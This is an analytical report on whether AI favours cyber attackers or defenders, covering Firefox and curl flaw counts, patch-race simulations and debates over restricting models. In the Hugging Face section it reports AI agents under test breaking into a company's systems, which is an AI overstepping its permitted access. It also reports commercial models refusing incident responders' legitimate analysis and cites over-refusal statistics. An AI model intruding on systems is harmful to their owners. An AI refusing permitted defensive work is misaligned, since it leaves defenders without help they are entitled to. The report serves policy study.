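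Evidence from before AI is mixed on whether software flaws run out. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other, according to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). The share of flaws in Google's Chrome browser that more than one party found rose from 2 percent in 2009 to 19.1 percent in 2016, according to the security site Naked Security. That could mean fewer flaws were left or more people were searching. But in a private collection of unknown flaws, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent over 14 years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

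AI may increase this overlap. In August, for example, two teams reported the same PHP flaw on the same day. If attackers and defenders use similar models, each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have found.

### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

Mozilla makes the boldest claim that software flaws will run out. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. He argues that elite human researchers could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found. Firefox's developers build it in separate parts so that people can understand it, which limits how strange its flaws can be. If Holley is right, even a much more capable model would not discover a new category of flaws in the browser.

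Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. These numbers fit two explanations. Mythos Preview may have found most of the remaining flaws, in which case the next model will find far fewer. Or each stronger model may be able to find flaws that earlier ones couldn't, in which case the next model could find just as many.

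The twelvefold increase also overstates the difference between the models. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that after the first 22 fixes, Mozilla's engineers built their own system for running many AI searches in parallel. Even Opus 4.6 found many more flaws with this system. So Mozilla got both a stronger model and a better way of searching within about two months.

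Carlini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. At the two mildest severity levels, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Because each model had the same number of attempts, these results support the deeper-layer explanation, at least for that step between models.

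The best test would be to run a later model on the code that Mythos Preview had already searched. Mozilla's later security notices can't be used for this comparison. They list most outside reports separately, but they group many internal finds together without giving the number or the model that found them. Firefox 150 had 41 entries, three of them grouped, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla (2026) listed 63 entries for Firefox 153 in July, also with three grouped. Mozilla listed 58 for Firefox 154 in August, with four grouped.

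Outsiders were still finding plenty of flaws three and four months after the big cleanup. One OpenAI researcher reported eight across the two releases, seven of them in Firefox's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine, which runs code from websites. Some of the flaws outsiders found may have been in new code, and more people may have been searching. But Firefox clearly still had flaws to find, and Mozilla itself had said it had not found them all.

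**Stronger models can also make known flaws more dangerous.** Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write exploits for the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The number of flaws worth attacking can therefore grow even when nobody adds code, as happened with the old PHP bug behind PHP2Shell. Mozilla reduces this risk by fixing suspicious memory errors without first checking whether anyone can exploit them. Projects that fix only the flaws attackers can use today may have to fix the rest when a better model comes out.

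### The record of curl

Curl has a longer public record, and several AI systems have searched it in turn. Before Mythos Preview, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, according to Stenberg, curl's lead developer. He wrote in May that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find.

| Search of curl | Possible flaws or other issues reported | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1, low severity |
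| Trail of Bits, a security company, June 2026 | 22 | At least 1 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5, all low severity |

The November result is the best evidence that serious flaws are running out in at least one project. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 36 of the 45 reports were ordinary bugs with no security importance, partly because curl's maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a security flaw. He found the flaws so trivial that he might leave the program if later reports are no better.

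However, these searches account for only a small part of what people found. Curl's maintainers confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by November, compared with at most 24 in any year up to mid-2025. On June 12, Stenberg wrote that 18 were awaiting publication. Once those were published, the next release fixed nine more. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) then announced another 22 for October, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. If that flaw was already in the code in May, the Mythos Preview scan missed it. The rise from nine to 22 may partly reflect timing, because the maintainers refused vulnerability reports throughout July.

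In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposes a test that depends less on how many people are searching. If tools have found nearly all the old flaws, the flaws they find next should be in recently written code. In April, neither the average age of curl's flaws nor the number of bug fixes had begun to fall. AISLE has since reported a flaw that had been in curl for more than 25 years, the oldest yet. AISLE sells this kind of search, but the flaw's age shows that earlier tools had missed old flaws.

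If the number of hidden flaws is steady, it equals the number found each year multiplied by the average number of years a flaw stays hidden. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, reports that the average curl flaw was about eight years old when someone found it. At 24 flaws a year, the record at the time, that gives a rough estimate of 190 hidden flaws in curl.

The 81 flaws confirmed in curl in 2026 would be more than 40 percent of the estimated total, so discoveries should drop sharply within a year or two. If they don't, curl either had many more flaws than estimated or is gaining new ones quickly. The estimate counts only flaws that people would eventually have found with older methods, and AI may be finding others.

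### When does the number of flaws fall?

Suppose new code adds A hidden flaws to a program each month, and defenders find and fix a share F of all its flaws each month. The total falls as long as fixes outnumber additions, and it eventually settles at A/F.

| Flaws added each month (A) | Share fixed each month (F) | Change in the first month | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | -10 | 500 |
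| 10 | 10% | -90 | 100 |
| 30 | 10% | -70 | 300 |
| 6 | 10% | -94 | 60 |
| 150 | 10% | +50 | 1,500 |

Using AI to fix flaws five times as fast cuts the long-run total from 500 to 100. If AI also helps developers write three times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total settles at 300. But if automatic checks catch 80 percent of the new flaws before release, six reach users each month and the total falls to 60. The total gets halfway to its long-run level in about seven months at a 10 percent fix rate, and in almost three years at 2 percent.

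Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. If the 2025 fixes roughly kept up with new flaws, the developers removed about 17 months' worth in April and would not have to repeat that effort every month to stay ahead.

Developers can also delete old code, which removes any flaws in it without anyone having to find them. Curl's maintainers plan to drop several features, including NTLM (an old login method) and SMB (a file-sharing protocol).

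The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Suppose today's best model can find only 400 of the 1,000. Once defenders fix those, searching again with the same model will find few more, but the next model may find another 300, which would open a new offense window in code that seemed clean.

The supply of flaws can still run out. If each generation finds half of the remaining flaws, five generations remove 97 percent of the original ones. The share of generations that open a window, which is p in the formulas for how often limits overlap, would then fall over time. GPT-6 Astra's higher success rate at finding unknown flaws in real products suggests that software in general had not reached that point by September.

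The number of flaws would also fall faster in some programs than in others. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, while many other projects have only one volunteer.

### Will AI-written code have fewer flaws?

Anthropic expects AI to produce new software with far fewer security flaws, but the CSIS warning about AI-generated code counts against that prediction. Stenberg writes that AI reviewers regularly catch mistakes before they enter curl, but that AI tools sometimes suggest fixes that are incomplete or add new bugs. In November, people still had to write most of the fixes for the problems Anthropic's scanner had found.

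How new code is reviewed may matter more than who writes it. Mozilla plans to have AI check every change to Firefox as developers submit it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a similar future in which AI finds and repairs flaws before software reaches users. Attackers would then need a model that can find flaws the developer's model missed. A stronger generation might provide one, but defenders with early access to that model could use it to recheck their code first.

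Holley warns that his argument may not hold if AI writes so much code that people can no longer understand it. Flaws could then become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. The claim that Firefox has only flaws that humans can understand depends on developers keeping its code understandable.

AI can also translate old programs into safer languages such as Rust, which prevent many mistakes in handling memory, a common source of serious flaws. In the fall of 2026, developers used AI to rewrite curl in Rust in a little over three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. But Stenberg estimates that such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 flaws that year. While the AI was working, curl's maintainers also fixed about 200 bugs that remained in the Rust version. Safer languages also let programmers bypass some protections for work close to the hardware,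 and Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in code that did this.

Changing a program's design can remove a group of flaws at once. After several researchers escaped Firefox's protective sandbox in similar ways, Mozilla stopped fixing the individual flaws and locked the part of the program that all of those attacks had altered. Its engineers later saw AI models try the same kind of attack many times and fail.

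Formal verification goes furthest toward ruling out flaws. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. If the proof and its assumptions are correct, no future model can find a flaw that breaks a proved property. The work has been so expensive that engineers have mostly used it for small, critical programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with 176,000 in curl, and needed a proof of roughly 200,000 lines.

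AI could greatly reduce the work these proofs take, but somebody still has to decide what to prove. Several of the curl flaws that AISLE found were errors in deciding whether a connection or login was still valid. To rule them out, engineers would first have to define exactly when each can be safely reused. If they missed a condition, the program could match its specification and still let an attacker in.

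## Who gains when attackers and defenders get the same model?

A better model can help attackers more than defenders even when both sides have it, because an exploit takes fewer steps than a patch and users still have to install the patch. This may weaken one argument against limits on AI, which is that defensive AI improves as fast as offensive AI, so new models should leave the balance unchanged. There are also early signs that models are improving faster at attack than at repair.

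### Why equal growth can favor attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their efforts equally. For software, their answer depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 of them at random. On average they have only one in common, so attackers know nine flaws that defenders have missed. If each side finds 50, attackers know 25 that defenders have missed. If each side finds 90, the number is back down to nine, and it reaches zero when both find all 100. In general, if attackers find A of a program's N flaws and defenders find D, the average number that only attackers know is:

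A × (N - D) / N

If both sides search equally hard, the number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders have missed rises until each side has found half of the flaws, then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, both sides have searched so little that they rarely find the same flaw. Later, defenders have covered almost everything and attackers have few gaps to use. Similarly, half a border wall does little to stop an invader who can go around it.

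In some contests, equal increases in resources on both sides never come to favor the defender. A warship's interceptors sometimes miss, and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through. Software is different only if defenders can find nearly all of its flaws, which may soon be possible for curl but isn't yet for most programs.

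A new generation of AI can also move a program back toward the offensive stage. Suppose attackers and defenders have each found a random 90 of the 100 flaws that current models can detect, which leaves about 9 known only to attackers. A new model then makes another 100 flaws detectable. If each side can still find only 90, now spread at random over all 200, the number known only to attackers rises to about 50.

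The formula assumes that each side finds flaws at random. Two sides using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which favors defense, as Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. But the formula also assumes that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, the flaw stays useful until users install a patch, so defenders may find every flaw and still suffer attacks.

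### Defenders' advantages and costs

Defenders start with several advantages. A company has the source code of its own products, while an outsider may have only the compiled program, which is harder to analyze. Defenders can use the best models openly, with the developer's help, and some get them before release. They can also share what they learn. Attackers often can't because they have to work in secret, as Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

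Access to source code doesn't give defenders an advantage with open-source software, which anyone can read. Their advantage with other software may also shrink as models get better at analyzing compiled programs.

Defenders can have better access to models than attackers only while developers restrict those models. If everyone could use the newest model without safeguards, defenders would lose that advantage, so someone who argues that defenders don't need limits can't also count on it.

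Withers thought in 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but that rising costs could reverse this. The most capable models do better when they run for longer, which costs more. Defenders have to pay to search all their systems, while an attacker can choose to search only one part. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but the newest models have remained expensive to run, and defenders need those models if attackers have them.

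Suppose a thorough search for security flaws costs $1,000 per program and a company uses 500 programs. The company would pay $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker could search one for $1,000. However, most companies use the same popular programs, and one search can protect every user. If 10,000 companies shared the $1,000 cost of checking a program, each would pay ten cents. The cost argument is strongest for software and network settings that only one organization has, since nobody else will pay to check them.

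Mistakes also harm defenders more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools slows their adoption in critical sectors, where reliability is essential. Attackers don't have to wait for such checks. An attacker may not care if an AI tool accidentally crashes the target, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network.

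Some organizations can't use a new model well even if they get it on the same day as everyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organizations that run old computer systems and face attackers with better AI, but can't put defensive AI to use. A water utility with one overworked technician gains little from a model that finds 500 flaws in an afternoon, because the technician can't fix them that fast.

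### Do models attack and repair equally well?

The most direct way to compare a model's skill at attack and repair is to have it do both on the same software. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the flaw's visible effects, and a repair succeeded if it removed them.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
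|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, but at only three more repairs. This is evidence against the claim that attack and repair improve equally fast, though the comparison covers only two models and one type of flaw. The small difference in repairs could be due to chance.

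The result varied with the software. Five other test environments had flaws and solutions that were not public. Repairs scored higher than attacks in two of them and lower in three. Repairs scored higher on both sets of cryptographic problems. So neither side has a general advantage, and a developer can't judge a new model's effect from a single average.

A patch that stops one attack may still leave the software open to another. Heldt and colleagues found that in 92 of 524 tests, a different exploit worked after the original no longer did. Some of these tests were on unfinished patches, so the share could be lower for finished ones.

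*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared patches from three Claude models for 112 past bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped the known crash in 77.7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 84.8 percent and Opus 4.7 in 90.2 percent. Fewer patches passed the tests that the software's developers had written to check how a correct patch should behave, with rates of 43.8, 48.2 and 60.7 percent, respectively. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests.

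For example, PHP's function for making a list of numbers had a bug that made it crash on certain inputs. A careless patch could prevent the crash by rejecting mixed inputs that the function is supposed to accept, which would stop the attack but break websites that relied on the feature. Models are getting better at repair, but a person still has to check whether each patch does what the developers intended.

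The need to keep a service running can remove the defender's lead. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 live contests in which two teams of AI agents each defended one machine while attacking an identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, while attackers gained access in 28.3 percent. But defenders patched a flaw and kept the service fully available in 23.9 percent of cases, and in 15.2 percent they also kept every intruder out.

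Under these stricter measures of defense, the differences between attackers and defenders were too small to rule out chance. Each contest lasted only 15 minutes, and a longer one might have helped either side. The defenders began with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only a network address.

### A simulated race between attackers and defenders

None of these tests covers the whole race from finding a flaw to protecting users. Landolt and colleagues simulated that race to work out how an AI developer should release a new model. The developer moves first, by choosing whether to release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some number of weeks before attackers, or withhold it from both.

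The attacker and defender then race for 48 rounds, each of which stands for about a week. In every round, each side can attempt one step:

- **The attacker** has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round.
- **The defender** has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it.

After the defender releases a patch, the share of users who have installed it grows steadily and reaches 100 percent in about nine weeks. This rate is based on Edgescan's 63-day average, and a better AI model doesn't change it. The attacker can also use the released patch as a shortcut to building an exploit.

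Each attempt to find a flaw, build an exploit, or write or test a patch has some chance of success, which depends on the AI model. Nobody has measured these chances, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results and developers' reports. The attacker's estimated chance of building an exploit in a given week rose from 4 percent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to 26 percent with Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose from 9 to 31 percent.

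Landolt and colleagues then calculated the best strategy for each side. They measured defender welfare by starting at zero and subtracting both the damage from attacks and a small cost for using AI. One unit of damage is the harm an exploit does in a week when no user has the patch. The results below are for a race over two flaws.

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Attack frequency | Defender welfare |
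|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.27 | -13.79 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 0.34 | -13.22 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 0.26 | -9.47 |

When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about 25% more frequent and defender welfare barely changed. Damage probably started sooner but also ended sooner, because defenders released patches earlier. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

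Giving only the defender the newer model, with the attacker one generation behind, raised defender welfare by 3.75. That is more than six times the gain from upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't give defenders this lead, because they have to use the old model too.

The simulation supports, only in a limited sense, the first premise of the treadmill argument, that each capability generation opens an offense window. Defenders in the simulation are not much worse off after a public release than before it, and mainly lose the improvement that a head start would have given them. A developer that wanted to protect defenders as well as possible would still have a reason to restrict every new model, even if releasing each one immediately would do little extra harm.

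### Why faster models can put attackers ahead

The estimated chances also show how long each side takes on average. The average number of weeks for a step is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success, so a step with a 25 percent chance takes four weeks. The following times are calculated from the paper's estimates for a single flaw. They include one week for releasing the patch, which always succeeds, and nine weeks for all users to install it.

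| Model both sides use | Attacker has an exploit (weeks) | Defender releases a patch (weeks) | All users have the patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 22.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 19.2 |

Both sides become much faster with newer models, but the lead shifts from the defender to the attacker. With GPT-4o, the defender releases a patch 4.6 weeks before the attacker has an exploit, whereas with Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit 3.1 weeks before the patch. Landolt and colleagues describe the attacker as finishing first in general, but their own estimates put the defender ahead with the two oldest models.

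One of the two reasons for the change is that the panel thought models had improved more at building exploits than at repair. The chance of building an exploit in a given week rose 6.5 times from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose only 3.4 and 3.1 times. If both patching chances had also risen 6.5 times, the defender would release a patch after 7.2 weeks, almost exactly when the attacker was ready.

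The other reason is that installation takes nine weeks whichever model people use, so its share of the defender's total time grows from about a fifth with GPT-4o to almost half with Mythos Preview. Even if every step succeeded on the first attempt, the attacker would have an exploit after two weeks, while full protection would take 13 weeks.

Studying the patch also becomes more useful to attackers. With GPT-4o, turning a released patch into an exploit takes almost 17 weeks on average, and by then every user has installed the patch. With Mythos Preview, it takes about three and a half weeks, when most users still haven't installed it. In the simulation, studying the patch stops helping attackers if all users install patches within about two weeks.

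Faster installation would therefore help defenders more than a similar improvement in their AI. With Mythos Preview, doubling the chances of writing and testing a patch would protect all users three weeks sooner, while installing patches twice as fast would protect them four and a half weeks sooner.

Exactly when the lead changes is uncertain because the panel's members disagreed. If the chance of building an exploit with GPT-4o was 6 percent instead of 4, which is within the normal spread of their estimates, the attacker was already ahead with that model. The attacker's lead with Mythos Preview is more robust and would remain after a similar change in the defender's favor, from 26 percent to 18. However, all five members were the same language model, so they could all have made the same mistake.

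Other assumptions make the defender look too strong. The simulated defender can always see how far the attacker has progressed, which no real defender can do. The simulation also allows at most three flaws, while Project Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious ones. On the other hand, the simulated attacker aims only to cause damage, and the cost of an attack never makes it give up.

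### What happened at companies with a head start

Project Glasswing has provided some evidence about defender-first release. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American members of the project with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. After the launch, the number of flaws the members disclosed more than doubled relative to the Chinese companies, and the members took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

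Attackers don't seem to have used the additional flaws. Both before and after the launch, they exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws in the members' products within three months of disclosure. Public exploit code increased roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers could have used at least some of the additional flaws. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable targets.

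These findings are evidence against the fear that disclosing many more flaws would immediately cause many more attacks, but they don't show that the head start prevented any. If members had found flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall, but so far it hasn't. Mosk notes that many attacks in the first six months probably relied on exploits built before the launch.

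The numbers are also too small to test the simulation's prediction that a head start reduces attacks by only about a quarter. They rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The data also stop at the release of a patch, so they don't show when users installed it.

Some of the benefit may have reached companies outside the project. Independent researchers who had worked only on members' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in them after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of that change may have begun before the launch, but it suggests that these researchers looked for flaws elsewhere when AI took over part of their work.

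### Would the best head starts overlap?

A head start helps defenders in the simulation, but if each head start lasts longer than the time until the next model arrives, the developer will always have a limit in place.

Landolt and colleagues calculated the best head start for each new model by weighing the benefit to defenders against the cost to the developer of delaying its release. Because the panel's estimates were uncertain, they repeated the calculation 150 times with different values. Some head start was better than immediate release in 80 to 95 percent of cases. Their median results for a single flaw can be compared with the actual release dates:

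| Model | Best head start | Time until the next model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (Nov 24, 2025) | 19 weeks (133 days) | 73 days, to Opus 4.6 | 60 days |
| Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026) | 11 weeks (77 days) | 61 days, to Mythos Preview | 16 days |
| Mythos Preview (Apr 7, 2026) | 12 weeks (84 days) | 63 days, to Mythos 5 | 21 days |

If Anthropic had given defenders the best head start with each of these models, some limit would have been in force continuously from November 2025 until at least the end of June 2026. It actually released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to the public immediately, so the first two overlaps are hypothetical.

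The result depends on which models need a head start. If Mythos 5 was only an upgrade and didn't need one, the next head start would have come with GPT-6 Astra, 149 days after Mythos Preview, leaving about two months without a limit. But if defenders have two flaws to fix at once, and real defenders have far more, the best head start for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks, or 168 days, and overlaps with Astra's.

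The ranges around the medians are wide. For Opus 4.6, the middle 80 percent of results ran from 2 to 15 weeks, and a two-week head start would have ended long before Mythos Preview arrived. The best head start also gets shorter as delay costs the developer more. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that cost, so they chose a value from the range where the decision was not obvious.

The simulation also has only one AI developer, and attackers can't get the new model until that developer releases it. In reality, as in Commey's model, attackers may find a substitute sooner, such as a rival developer's similar model. But most of the head starts in the table are shorter than the four to seven months that open-weight models usually take to catch up on cyber tasks, so these head starts could still keep the new abilities from many attackers.

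Each calculation covers one generation and starts with no unfinished repairs. A backlog from the previous generation could make the best head start longer than the simulation's estimate, or shorter if the newer model helps defenders finish the old repairs.

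## Do the limits slow defenders too?

Limits on AI models do slow some defenders. In July 2026, a model's safeguards blocked a company's security team while it was responding to a break-in. A more serious objection is that limits prolong the offense window they are supposed to cover, and with it the need for the limits. The argument is that defenders without the best models take longer to secure their systems, so D grows, while capable attackers steal the restricted model or find a substitute.

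How much this matters depends on how much a better model could reduce D. A team investigating a break-in can use a stronger model at once. Patching would speed up less, because people still do most of the work after a model has found a flaw.

### The Hugging Face lockout

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The team wanted AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the order of events, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

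To do this, the team had to send a model large amounts of real attack material, including commands and exploits. The team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attack data left the company.

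Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a longer account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work."

The incident quickly became an argument about policy. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who saw no reason for American models to refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. In its written account, the company was milder. It said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders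 to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an attack.

Nobody outside Hugging Face knows how much time its team lost to the refusals. The company had already detected the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort security alerts, and its account leaves out how long the team spent on the commercial models before switching.

Most organizations would have found the switch harder. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models. Other companies may wait months for the chips and lack staff who can run a large model. They can rent a model without the provider's filters, but dedicated capacity is often scarce. They can also send refused requests to a smaller model they control, but then they have to maintain two models.

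Older models also refused defenders' requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, including 34.3 percent of those to analyze malicious software and 43.8 percent of those about making a system harder to attack. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed the claims of permission from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent.

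Those models are too old for the percentages to describe current ones. But the result about permission reflects a problem that remains. An attacker can also claim to be a defender, so a developer that wants to treat the two differently has to check users' identities outside the conversation.

Defenders who had not passed such a check ran into the limits on Fable. Two authors at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had no direct access to Mythos and "rapidly hit a wall" when they tried Fable for security work after its June release. Anthropic has since stopped blocking searches for flaws in source code, but it still blocks public users from writing exploits.

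### Schneier and Rescorla on restriction

Bruce Schneier draws a much stronger conclusion from the Hugging Face incident. His *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* calls all attempts at control "futile," including vetted access, export controls, blocked requests and pauses in AI research. Most such rules apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run themselves. Schneier adds that small models with good supporting software can match the best ones, so any American lead lasts only a few months. The limits also keep defenders and security researchers from using the best tools.

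Schneier also argues that defenders will keep needing the newest models, because attackers will use them against software that older models wrote. The treadmill argument has a similar premise, that new models give attackers new ways in, but its conclusion is that limits will keep returning, while Schneier concludes that they will keep doing harm. He wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cyber capabilities.

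A delay of a few months can be useful, so calling the limits "futile" goes too far. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, and some well-staffed defenders can finish their repairs in that time. Attackers also can't always run a model they can download. Schneier's example of an unrestricted rival is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. An attacker could rent access instead, but the provider could then monitor the attacker or cut off access.

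*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) finds safeguards on hosted models modestly effective. Rescorla thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users, however, because they can download an open-weight model and remove its trained refusals with little loss of ability. At best, a developer can force these attackers to use slightly weaker models and supply their own computing power.

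Rescorla thinks AI currently favors attackers in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. Both sides have similar tools, and attackers can often use a flaw before defenders install a patch. He therefore wants governments to focus on reducing the damage from misuse. They could give money and guidance to hospitals, power and water systems, and widely used open-source projects. He also sees promise in using AI to rewrite old code in safer languages, although he considers the security benefits unproven.

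One detail in Rescorla's report supports releasing models to defenders first. He expects that in many cases attackers will find flaws before defenders can patch them, but he treats Mozilla's repair of Firefox as an exception because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. If early access explains the exception, temporarily keeping the model from attackers helped at least one well-staffed defender.

Some governments may also have stopped relying on restriction. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes) urged organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, took this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users.

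### From managing access to promoting it

Ee and Kraprayoon defend managed access, but they argue that defenders will waste the time it provides unless someone helps them use it. They compare it to Covid lockdowns, which gave countries time to develop and distribute vaccines. China kept the virus under control for two years. But its vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. Lifting limits on AI could also cause serious harm if hospitals and utilities are no better protected than when the limits began.

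Their alternative is modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated Covid vaccines. The government would first decide whom to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and the software that many sectors share. AI developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools for particular jobs and test them on simulated copies of real control systems. Finally, engineers would install the tools at organizations that can't do it themselves.

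ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Ee and Kraprayoon think vendors have little reason to build such tools on their own, because the customers are few and have very different needs. Governments could create a market by promising to buy tools that meet a set standard.

For a water utility, this would probably help more than unrestricted access to the newest model, which its staff might not have time to use. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because it had skilled staff and only needed the model to answer.

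The plan could also help with later generations of AI. A hospital that has trained its staff and tested a patching tool may be able to switch the tool to a newer model without starting again. But Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that training skilled staff could take years, so several new generations might arrive before the program reached most of the organizations it was meant for.

### Attackers without substitutes

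Schneier's argument applies better to spy agencies and organized criminals than to amateurs, who usually have to wait until a model is freely available. Removing a limit therefore adds much more to an amateur's abilities than to an agency's. IAPS expects autonomous attacks to be highly opportunistic and to exploit years of neglected security. The organizations with the most neglected systems tend to be the slowest to patch.

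Schneier himself describes this danger in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He points out that doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to blow up bridges, but they rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches them a moral code. AI can give the same ability to people without that training. A safeguard that stopped only unskilled people would therefore still protect against a group that worries him.

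Safeguards that an expert could remove can still deter casual attackers, many of whom won't make the effort. But the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described in November already relied on cheap open-weight models and ready-made hacking programs. Opportunistic attackers can therefore get older abilities elsewhere, and a limit on the newest model denies them only the abilities added since.

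Defenders who need restricted abilities can apply for vetted access, and developers can admit more of them. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its vetted program after the break-in, but Hugging Face had already done its analysis with GLM-5.2. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said the problem was the lack of a verified way for incident responders to get past the safeguards, not the safeguards themselves.

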